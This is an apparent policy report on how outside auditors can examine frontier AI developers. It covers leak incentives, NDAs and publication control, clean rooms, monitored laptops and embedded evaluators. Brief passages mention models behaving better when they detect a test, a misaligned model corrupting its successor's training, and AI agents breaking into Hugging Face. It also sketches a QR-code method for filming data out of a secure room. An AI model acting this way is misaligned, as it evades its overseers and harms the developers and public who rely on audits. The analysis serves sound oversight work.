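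The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let *G* be the gain from a leak, *q* the chance that the developer discovers and proves it, *D* the damage it does and *A* the most the auditor could pay. In purely financial terms, leaking pays if

*G* > *q* × min(*D*, *A*).

The smaller of *D* and *A* matters because nobody can collect more than the auditor has. In an invented example, a rival would pay $5 million for a training method, losing it would cost the developer $200 million, and a small non-profit auditor could pay at most $4 million. If a leak had a 20% chance of being detected and proved, the auditor's expected loss would be 20% of $4 million, or $800,000, against a gain of $5 million. Even if the developer caught every leak, the auditor would pay $4 million and still gain $1 million overall.

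Insurance doesn't restore the balance. It could help the developer recover more after an accident, but insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. If one did pay, the money would come from the insurer, not the leaker.

The inequality omits many factors, most of which favor keeping the secret. Auditors, for example, depend on their reputations. If exposure would also cost the non-profit $20 million in future funding, its expected loss rises to 20% of $24 million, or $4.8 million, and a slightly higher chance of detection would make leaking unprofitable. PwC Australia suffered this kind of loss. In 2023, Australians learned that one of its partners had shared the government's confidential tax plans with colleagues despite signing confidentiality agreements, and the firm later sold its government consulting business for one dollar. The threat of that loss hadn't deterred the partner,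 and the leak took years to come out.

Criminal law adds a penalty that doesn't depend on what the auditor can pay. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States, with a maximum of ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and they may not be able to bring someone who has left the country to trial.

A non-profit as an organisation has little use for a bribe, and a leak is more likely to come from one of its employees. She might take a better-paid job at a rival of the audited developer and use what she remembers. She would keep the extra salary, while the developer's claim would be mainly against the non-profit. The chance of proving that an idea came from her memory might be 2% instead of 20%. Even if she stood to lose $2 million in savings and future earnings, her expected loss would then be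 only $40,000.

Developers can make leaks easier to trace by giving each auditor a slightly different copy of a document, so that a copied passage can be traced to the auditor who received it. This barely helps if the leaker paraphrases. Penalties can't deter leaks caused by carelessness or hacking, because the auditor hasn't chosen to leak anything. Someone who leaks out of conviction may also accept the punishment. Contracts probably work best against an established organisation that could lose years of work, and least well against a departing employee who remembers what they read.

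### What binds financial auditors

Accountants have long handled other companies' secrets, and those who leak them risk more than contract damages. A professional code forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information without consent, with listed exceptions, and an accountant who breaks it can lose her licence. In 2013 Scott London, a senior partner at KPMG in Los Angeles, admitted passing clients' secrets to a friend who traded shares on them. KPMG resigned as auditor of two of the companies, and a court later sentenced London to 14 months in prison. Investigators can search share-trading records, but they would have no comparable trail to follow if a rival AI developer used what an auditor remembered in its own training run.

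American law also limits what a financial auditor may keep confidential. If she finds signs of an illegal act at a listed company, she must tell its management and make sure its audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the company doesn't deal with it, she must report to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC herself, and no NDA can remove that duty. An AI auditor who finds something equally serious can rely only on the NDA exceptions her organisation negotiated.

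Financial auditing also has more specific rules on moving between jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year. No general rule bans firms from auditing competitors, and the largest firms routinely do so with separate teams. This suggests that AI companies could protect themselves without requiring an auditor to work only for them.

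AI auditing lacks the institutions that enforce these duties, and AI auditors are not currently licensed. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, with the power to fine them or bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would help with the deterrence problem, because even a person with few assets can lose the right to practise.

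### Who controls the report

An NDA that protects a developer's secrets can also let the developer influence what the public learns. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks who asked not to be named.

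According to those people, the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the material a company regards as its most valuable property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors would like to know how a developer rewards its model during training, and so would anyone checking whether the training encourages the model to deceive people. Even if both sides acted in good faith, they could disagree about whether to include such details in a public report.

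Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, but by 8 October Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that its established partners choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to check and approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that an evaluator may tell readers if the cuts were extensive.

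On their own, two anonymous sources would be weak evidence about a private negotiation, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with letting the firm publish "without editorial control", and new firms are the evaluators least able to refuse Anthropic's terms. Anthropic is right that newcomers may misread what they find, but it could address this by correcting their factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to make such corrections, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions.

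OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time for the developer to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers also give software companies time to make fixes, since an early report could help attackers. But the delay needs an end date, or the developer can block a report by never finishing the repair.

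### The terms OpenAI and its assessors agreed

By mid-November, two of OpenAI's four assessors had disclosed their publication terms in some detail. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, summarized what it may publish, and Mowshowitz quotes that summary.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may ask to cut | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
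| What the assessor may say about the cuts | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| What it may not publish | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What it may say about limits on access | What it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined | The conditions and limits of its work, including any refusal to confirm an employee's account |

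Transluce has editorial control over its report and will give a complete, unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The unredacted version matters most for the internal models. Transluce will have access to at least one of them, and if it finds that the model deceives people, it will report this to the committee but not to the public.

Apollo's rule on conversations has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it also gives OpenAI power over evidence that documents can't supply. If an engineer says her team skipped a safety check and no document records this, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said.

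Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal. This right has a practical advantage over a right to publish evidence, because Apollo can describe a restriction without revealing the secret behind it. It also gives OpenAI a reason to avoid unreasonable restrictions, since readers will hear about them.

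Within three weeks, Apollo had complained in public. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Outsiders learned of the disagreement months before any report was due, whereas an ordinary NDA could have kept it private until then or permanently. Chen's disappointment also suggests that an assessor that wants to be invited to the next project may hesitate to use its right to speak publicly.

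### Settling arguments about secrecy

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can go to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as an independent oversight body, and the committee is a better judge than the manager whose work is under review. But the committee is part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so nobody outside the organisation decides the dispute.

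The developer and the auditor could instead appoint an arbitrator, who would sign her own confidentiality agreement, read the disputed passage and decide within a fixed time whether it may appear. Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, would suit these disagreements. Each side would submit a version of the passage, and the arbitrator would have to pick one. A developer that blacked out a whole page to hide one number would probably lose, as would an auditor who insisted on printing a working attack. Arbitration adds one more person who could leak sensitive information, and it would be hard to find someone with the technical knowledge and no ties to either side.

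Many disputes would matter less if different readers received different reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a summarised or redacted version for the public and a full one for the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Giving regulators the full report does the most to protect the public, because if only the board receives it, the people who learn of a serious problem may have financial reasons to keep it quiet.

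Fixing the wording of each claim before the work starts also helps. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators publicly report whether specific safety claims are true or false. If readers have a list of the claims written in advance, they can see which ones have no verdict, however much of the evidence the developer has cut.

The auditor also needs a way to report that the developer refused her access. Financial auditors give an adverse opinion when they have found that the accounts are materially wrong, but they qualify their opinion or decline to give one if the client has kept them from the evidence. This distinction could refine the adverse inference Brundage and colleagues propose. An AI auditor who can't see the incident log could write that she was unable to verify the number of incidents and that the developer gave no good reason for withholding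 it, which would be more accurate than calling the number false.

An auditor's refusal to give an opinion needs to have consequences, though. The SEC won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has declined to give an opinion, so companies let auditors see the books. Under the voluntary White House accord, a developer whose auditor declined to give an opinion would have to explain itself to its own board committee and perhaps to the press.

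### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Confidentiality rules also bind the people an auditor talks to. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI invited into its offices six weeks later. The three had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

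OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a significant breach of trust and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which they published on 8 October, they wrote that statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had until then been integral to working there (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Koch (2026),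 who helps whistleblowers at AI companies and so is not a neutral source, takes the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

These statements don't show who is right, which depends on what the researchers shared, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and what OpenAI's policies allowed at the time. A company must be able to dismiss staff who give away secrets without permission, even to an organisation with good intentions. But if employees can't tell what they are allowed to share, the safest response to any auditor's question is to say nothing, and interviews will yield little.

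In the audit contract, the developer can list the subjects that staff may discuss with the auditor, name someone who will decide unclear cases the same day, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. It should also send the list to its employees, since they won't normally see the contract.

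## Setting up clean rooms and company-issued devices

A developer can make leaks harder, instead of only punishing them, by controlling the computer on which the auditor reads its secrets. It can bring her into a clean room, where she may examine the material but not take a copy, or lend her a laptop for accessing it from her own office. Lawyers, merger advisers and academic researchers have worked under such controls for years. Their experience suggests that the controls work well against bulk copying of files but poorly against leaks of an idea that someone can remember.

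### A day in the clean room

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list controls for a clean room at an AI company. The list is meant for internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report to its board, but an outside auditor could follow the same rules. Gomez and colleagues would reserve the room for technical material, such as weights, security investigations and records of attacks on the model. Auditors who need only policies, personnel records or finance records would read them on the company's ordinary systems. This saves time, but Cathedral's agents found Anthropic's meeting transcripts in ordinary business software.

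The controls they list have different strengths and gaps.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual desktop on a separate network | Saving files on the auditor's own machine | Reading the files and remembering them |
| Connections only to named models | Sending material to websites or other AI services | Asking the named models for sensitive answers |
| No clipboard, external drives or screen capture | Copying whole files | Taking notes or photographing the screen |
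| A guarded room at headquarters for the most sensitive items | Bringing in phones and cameras | Remembering what the items say |
| A log of everything the auditor does | Denying later that she opened a file | Misuse that looks like ordinary reading |
| Records of who handled each piece of evidence | Changing evidence unnoticed | Leaving evidence out from the start |

When the auditor arrives, a guard checks her identity against the list of approved people and has her sign a visitors' log. She leaves her phone, laptop and smart watch in a locker. Inside, she logs in to a virtual desktop. The programs run on the developer's server and the files stay there, so her workstation displays the files without storing them.

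The auditor can use only the tools that both sides approved beforehand. To check the number of serious incidents, she might need the incident log, a search program, a spreadsheet and a text editor for her notes. If she needs anything else, the developer's security staff have to scan and load it for her. The server records which files she opens and when. Gomez and colleagues would keep passwords out of this record, since anyone who stole it could use them.

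Someone has to read the auditor's notes before she leaves the clean room. Gomez and colleagues' table has no rule for this step and leaves open who may read the activity log. Some gaps are understandable, because Gomez and colleagues drew the controls from other industries and did not test them at a developer. Without a rule, though, a reviewer could remove an embarrassing sentence by claiming that it is secret. The developer and the auditor can make this harder by agreeing in advance that counts, dates, severity grades and the auditor's own verdicts may leave without approval, while code, training settings and quoted text need it. If the reviewer cuts something, a sealed copy of the original page should stay in the room so that an arbitrator can compare the two versions.

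A developer can also limit how much an auditor sees. Gomez and colleagues cite a precedent in which Apollo Research studied the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, for a fixed period and at a limited rate. An auditor can still get useful results under such a limit. Suppose she may read 200 samples of reasoning a day for ten days, and the model plans to deceive someone in 1% of them. She can expect to find about 20 examples among the 2,000 samples, and her estimate of the rate would have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. But if the model did this only once in 10,000 samples, she would have an 82% chance of seeing no examples. The limit should therefore depend on how rare a behaviour the audit is meant to find.

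### Lending the auditor a laptop

Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company devices as an alternative to working on the developer's premises. Before the auditor receives the laptop, the developer encrypts the disk, turns off the USB ports, installs monitoring software and prevents her from installing anything else. She logs in with a password and a physical security key.

The company-issued laptop connects only to systems on an agreed list, perhaps the incident database and one unreleased model, and blocks everything else, including the auditor's own email. Ideally it opens a virtual desktop, which keeps files off the laptop in case it is stolen. Monitoring can range from listing the files opened to recording every keystroke, and the auditor should know what is recorded before using the laptop.

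When the auditor's login expires, the developer takes back the laptop and erases it. She needs to secure her working papers before then, or this routine erasure will destroy her evidence.

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) gives an example of detailed rules, though they would need changes to suit auditors. It applies to firms that provide services to OpenAI or on its behalf. A subcontractor must name everyone on a project 15 days before it starts, and nobody named may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The subcontractor must manage the devices centrally and be able to disable or wipe them remotely. When someone leaves, it must cut off their access within one business day. If OpenAI controls the login, the subcontractor must tell OpenAI within two hours. It must also keep security logs for at least a year and hand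 over relevant ones on request.

Under these rules, the subcontractor's own IT department manages the laptops. An auditor might prefer this to borrowing one from the developer, because her employer would control the monitoring. But she would lose much of the benefit if her employer had to hand over logs that showed how she tests models. The rule on security incidents would suit auditors even less, because it bars a subcontractor from notifying a regulator or any other outsider about an incident involving OpenAI's confidential data or systems unless OpenAI directs or the law requires the notification.

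A company-issued laptop is more convenient than a clean room but less secure, because the developer can't see who else is in the auditor's office or whether she is pointing a phone at the screen. Laptops therefore suit material that would do limited harm if a few pages got out, such as incident dates and summaries, while a list of unfixed security flaws should stay in the clean room. The developer could also have the laptop display the auditor's name faintly across every page to make photographs traceable.

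### Cameras and memory

How well these controls work depends heavily on how much data a thief needs to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each byte takes two characters to display, one photograph captures 2,500 bytes. Copying the model this way would take 400 million photographs, or almost 13 years at one per second. At the same rate, someone could photograph 10,000 lines of training code, 50 lines at a time, in less than four minutes.

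A ban on phones prevents this if the guards enforce it, but it doesn't stop an auditor from remembering a small idea, such as an unusual way of rewarding the model. An auditor who has seen which of six training methods worked will find it hard to recommend the other five to her next client, even if she tries to forget.

### Reading a rival's source code

American courts have dealt with this problem for years, because a company that sues a rival over a patent may need experts to read the rival's source code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a template for such cases, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Its source-code rules are optional, and the two sides can negotiate changes.

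Under those rules, the code's owner puts it on a secured computer in a secured room with no network connection, usually at its lawyers' office. The other side may read and search the code during business hours but may not copy it to any device. It can ask for paper copies of limited portions that it reasonably needs for court papers or testimony. It must keep these copies locked up and record who has inspected the code.

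Before an expert gets access, the side that hired her sends the owner her CV and a list of everyone who has paid her for work in her field over the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object and must explain its reasons in detail. If the dispute reaches a judge, the owner must show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. An AI developer that vets auditors could accept the same burden, which would make it harder to exclude a critic on vague suspicion.

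Because people remember what they read, the template restricts what they may do afterwards. Anyone who has seen the most sensitive material may not help to write or amend patent claims on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Otherwise, an expert could word a new patent so that it covered the product she had just studied. A similar rule for AI could, for two years, bar an auditor who has read one developer's training methods from advising another developer on training. She could still audit other developers, so the rule would restrict her less than a ban on working in the field. It would be harder to enforce than the patent rule, because patent filings can name the lawyers involved, but nobody publishes a list of who advises a developer.

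Apple has fought over the details of such orders at least twice. In 2013 a court approved a rule that the other side's reviewers leave their phones outside and use an encrypted computer supplied by Apple, even for their notes. Apple promised them a landline, according to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. In 2014 Apple asked another court to presume that any printout of more than 30 pages was excessive, and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* reports that the court rejected both limits as arbitrary and kept the test of what the reviewers reasonably needed. An auditor can use the same argument against a fixed limit on her notes, though a test as vague as reasonable need leads to more disputes.

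Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, describes protective orders as becoming more restrictive. It cites a 2012 article by Lydia Pallas Loren and Andy Johnson-Laird on what they called the "Overly-Protective Order". The restrictions they discuss include supervisors in the room, a rule that experts may take notes only by hand, and limits on studying the code anywhere else. Taking notes by hand slows down copying code, but also recording evidence accurately.

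One well-known leak of information protected by a court's confidentiality order happened outside the source-code room. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm failed to black out all the confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia in an expert's report, then put the report where Samsung's employees could read it. In 2014 the court ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in costs. An AI auditor could make the same mistake in a draft report, so the controls have to cover her drafts as well as the files she reads.

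### Clean teams in mergers

A company that wants to buy a competitor needs to see the competitor's prices and customer contracts to decide what it is worth. But the two companies must keep competing until the deal closes, and will go on competing if it fails. They therefore appoint a clean team, whose members see confidential material but, as Brundage and colleagues explain, stay out of decisions in which it could create a conflict of interest.

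A typical clean team consists of outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with a few employees who have no part in pricing or sales. They read the documents in a restricted online data room and give the buyer's managers totals and ranges instead of individual prices. A lawyer usually checks these summaries before the managers see them. If the deal fails, employees who served on the team often have to stay out of certain commercial jobs for six months or a year.

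Competition authorities can punish merging companies that share too much information before their deal is approved. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for acting as the owner of PT Portugal before it had permission. Among other things, Altice had received detailed commercial information outside any confidentiality agreement. Courts later reduced the fine slightly. The case shows that merging companies have a strong reason to use clean teams. It doesn't show how often clean teams leak, and the companies may never find out.

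Auditing organisations that send separate teams to competing developers rely on the same idea. This separation protects less than it does in a merger, because the same few experts may be the best people for both teams.

A clean team inside the developer could also protect the auditor's secrets. Some of the developer's staff have to supervise the room, read the notes and investigate alarms. If those people belong to the security department and may not discuss the auditor's work with the staff who train models, the developer is less likely to train on her questions. This arrangement costs little, but the auditor can't check that the staff follow the rule and has to trust that they do.

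### Secure rooms for researchers

Official statisticians pay particular attention to the results researchers take out of secure rooms. In the United States, approved researchers study confidential census and business records in locked research centres, mostly at universities, on terminals connected to the Census Bureau's servers. They swear an oath of confidentiality, and breaking it can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Officials check the results before researchers can take them away. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs a similar service and normally refuses to release counts below ten, because small counts can reveal people's identities.

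The checkers also look for results that are harmless separately but revealing together. Suppose an AI auditor writes down that a developer's last ten training runs used 40 million chip-hours on average, and later that nine of them averaged 35 million. Anyone with both numbers can work out that the tenth run used 10 × 40 − 9 × 35 = 85 million. Checkers who read each day's notes separately would miss this, so they need a record of everything already released.

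Statistical agencies can usually be more neutral about results than a developer can. A census official checking a wage table has little reason to care whether wages went up, while a developer's reviewer is reading criticism of her own employer. This conflict of interest is a good reason to use written rules that leave her little discretion.

The European Union has tried to limit large online platforms' discretion over researchers' access to their data. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives an approved request has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to provide access, and a regulator decides. AI developers could accept the same duty in an audit contract. A developer that objected to showing the incident log would then have to offer the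 auditor another way to test the claim.

A secure room doesn't help if the data in it is incomplete. In 2021 Facebook apologised to academics because a dataset it had shared with them omitted about half of its American users. The company blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed the problem when he compared the data with a report Facebook had published. AI auditors likewise need figures from outside the room to check the data against.

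### When the developer controls the machine

The lawsuits over OpenAI's use of copyrighted text are the closest precedent for inspecting an AI developer's own data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman and other authors look at its training data, which, according to Futurism, it had never let outsiders do before. The representatives would read the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and could not copy any of it.

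*Open AI to show its work*, a forum thread quoting a press report on the agreement, gives more of the rules. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a confidentiality agreement, and leave phones and cameras outside. OpenAI could let them take notes on a computer in the room. At the end of each day, the authors' lawyers would copy the notes to another device while OpenAI's representatives supervised. The rules are strict but workable, except that OpenAI might see its opponents' notes.

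The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines that the company provided. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of them, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted by MediaPost. The lawyers had no reason to think this was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and original file names, without which the lawyers considered the recovered data unreliable.

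OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folders on a temporary drive where the Times should not have kept its searches. It also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. Both accounts are consistent with an accident, and both confirm that work stored on the other side's machine can disappear when its engineers change something.

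In July 2026, the Times and 16 other media organisations made a more serious accusation, asking the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that a lawyer for some of the newspapers said OpenAI had for two years misrepresented its ability to search its training data and ChatGPT logs for their articles. The publishers say they learned this from questioning an OpenAI employee under oath. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they also accuse the company of concealing search tools it already had and of deleting ChatGPT conversations.

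These are claims by the company's opponents in a lawsuit, and most of the employee's testimony is redacted in the public documents. OpenAI denies wrongdoing in the wider case. But any auditor could face the problem they allege. Someone working in another company's room sees only the tools the company has put there, so she can't tell whether a search is impossible or the company just hasn't given her the tool for it. An auditor could ask the developer to list in writing the tools its own staff use to search each dataset, and to give her the same ones. If the list turned out to be false, she would at least have written evidence of the false statement.

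The same litigation shows that a developer and an inspector can reduce a dataset before anyone enters a clean room. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. In January 2026, a federal court upheld orders for a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample is about 1.4% of the original demand, but it is still large enough to measure anything that isn't extremely rare. OpenAI says it also restricts copying and printing.

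### What the developer learns about the auditor

The activity log that protects the developer also lets it see how the auditor works. The developer can learn what she suspects from her searches and what her test questions are from her prompts. If she types notes naming an engineer who spoke to her in confidence, a keystroke recorder captures the name. With a few days' warning, the developer could prepare its answers or fix only the problems she was about to find.

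Another difficulty is that a special audit login marks every prompt as part of a test, so the developer could send those prompts to a more cautious version of the model. Even if it doesn't, the model might detect the setting from the tools and instructions in the room, and Transluce found that models' answers tend to change slightly depending on who seems to be asking.

Keeping such a log conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' wish to stop the developer from watching the tests. Hurel and colleagues make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for logging and reviewing sessions, but make the developer alone responsible for reviewing patterns in the auditor's queries. Having the developer review queries makes sense as a defence against distillation, though it would give the developer a reason to read the questions.

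The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California deals with this by limiting the purpose of monitoring. The code's owner may watch the other side's experts, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code without permission. This limit is easier to respect when a person watches through a window than when software records the screen. In a lawsuit, a judge can punish a company that ignores the limit, but a private audit contract needs its own penalty for doing so.

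### Sharing control of the room

The simplest remedy for lost work is a backup. Each evening, the system saves an encrypted copy of the auditor's files to a second machine, and only she has the key. Nobody changes the first machine's setup until both sides have agreed in writing and checked the backup. This would probably have prevented the 2024 dispute, and it requires little more than some storage. The developer must accept keeping files on its premises that it can't read, and it should lock up the second machine so that the auditor can't carry the copy away.

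The developer and the auditor could also control the activity log jointly. The system encrypts the log so that opening it takes a key from each side, and every evening it sends both sides a digital fingerprint of the log, which would reveal any later change. An automatic alarm can still warn the developer about a large transfer or a login at three in the morning without showing it the auditor's questions. If the alarm goes off, the developer can end the session at once but needs the auditor's key, or an arbitrator's order, to read the details. In a real theft, the developer could wait hours to learn what was taken, so the contract should set a short deadline for handing over the key.

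A more expensive option is to have a neutral host, accepted by both sides, run the room and the computers, admit the auditor and check her notes against the agreed rules. The court template already lets the two sides inspect source code at another location they agree on, and Brundage and colleagues point out that regulators run their own test facilities for food, medical devices and vehicle emissions. With a neutral host, the developer no longer sees how the auditor works, and a reviewer with no stake in the findings decides which notes she may take out.

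But the host becomes one more organisation that could leak or be hacked, and an attractive target if it serves several developers. Moving the weights there would create a second copy of the developer's most valuable file. It makes more sense to send only documents and logs to the host, or to have the host run a locked room inside the developer's building. The host also needs an income that doesn't depend on pleasing developers. Products sold as "verifiable clean rooms" use secure hardware that is meant to reduce how much the host has to be trusted.

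If the auditor can bring her own software, the restricted tools no longer limit her. She can search the incident log in ways the developer didn't anticipate and compare her results with those from other companies. The developer will reasonably want to inspect the software first, in case it contains malicious code. The inspection takes time, and it shows the developer how she tests unless a clean team or an outside security firm carries it out.

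The auditor's software also makes hidden cameras more dangerous. A program could turn confidential files into a rapid series of QR codes on the screen, which a camera could film. The largest standard QR code holds almost 3,000 bytes, so at 30 codes a second, a ten-minute film would capture about 50 megabytes, enough for a great deal of source code. The developer can allow her programs in a room where guards search for cameras, but should refuse them on a laptop she uses at home, unless the laptop can access only material that could safely leak.

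Slow approval of an auditor's tools can do as much harm as refusal. A six-week audit has about 30 working days. If the auditor needs five extra programs, one after another, and the developer takes three working days to approve each, she loses half the audit. She can avoid much of this delay by using widely known open-source tools, which the developer's staff may have already checked, and by submitting her list before the audit begins. For later requests, the contract could require a decision within one working day and extend the audit by any time the developer takes beyond that.

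## Placing auditors inside the company

An *embedded auditor* works inside the developer for weeks or longer, with some of the access an employee has, so she can find things she wouldn't have known to request in a clean room. She can ask an engineer about an odd number the same afternoon, or notice that a written procedure describes a safeguard nobody has switched on. She will also overhear things unrelated to the audit, which makes embedding harder to secure than a clean room.

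### What tests of the finished model miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have used the model for a long time, and some of the worst harm could happen during that use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) corrupting the training of its successor. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the developer's monitoring covers every use of it, or what staff do after an alarm. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

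Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but a case OpenAI has described supports the argument. One of OpenAI's internal models, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. An outsider who received only the repaired version would not have known about the original problem unless OpenAI mentioned it.

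*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for embedding evaluators in the company. It proposes giving them access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. It argues that working on site can be safer for the developer than remote testing. A remote evaluator often needs an internet login that could be stolen, while an on-site evaluator can use the company's machines in a supervised room.

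They also concede that an embedded evaluator could in theory work from home, as a remote employee does. Being in the building is therefore separate from having deep access, and a developer can let evaluators work on site without giving them much deep access.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Other industries have had outsiders on the premises for decades. Government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks. Federal law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The findings go to the regulator and normally stay confidential, so a bank can show examiners its problem loans without revealing them to its customers.

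The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Its rules require the operator to give them an office and, once they have met the identification, security and radiation-safety requirements, the same access as regular plant employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. AI companies that promise "employee-like access" are volunteering something that nuclear operators have to provide.

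International inspectors face more restrictions. According to Charnock and colleagues, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency may visit only agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The inspected state can send its own people along, and each inspector needs its consent, partly to protect industrial secrets. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems.

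Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect, which is one reason the commission normally moves them after at most seven years. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings to show that her colleagues were too deferential to the bank. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason, and a court later dismissed her lawsuit.

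Examiners have leaked secrets too. A former New York Fed examiner who joined Goldman in 2014 obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York's financial regulator $50 million. Bank examinations have continued despite such cases because the law requires them, but an AI company might end a voluntary programme after its first leak.

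An embedded AI auditor has none of a bank examiner's legal powers. She can't question anyone under oath or arrive unannounced, and if the developer refuses a request, she can only complain or leave. Her influence comes mainly from what she may tell the public, which a bank examiner hardly needs to rely on. This gives an AI developer more reason than a bank to worry about what its auditor sees.

### Three short visits

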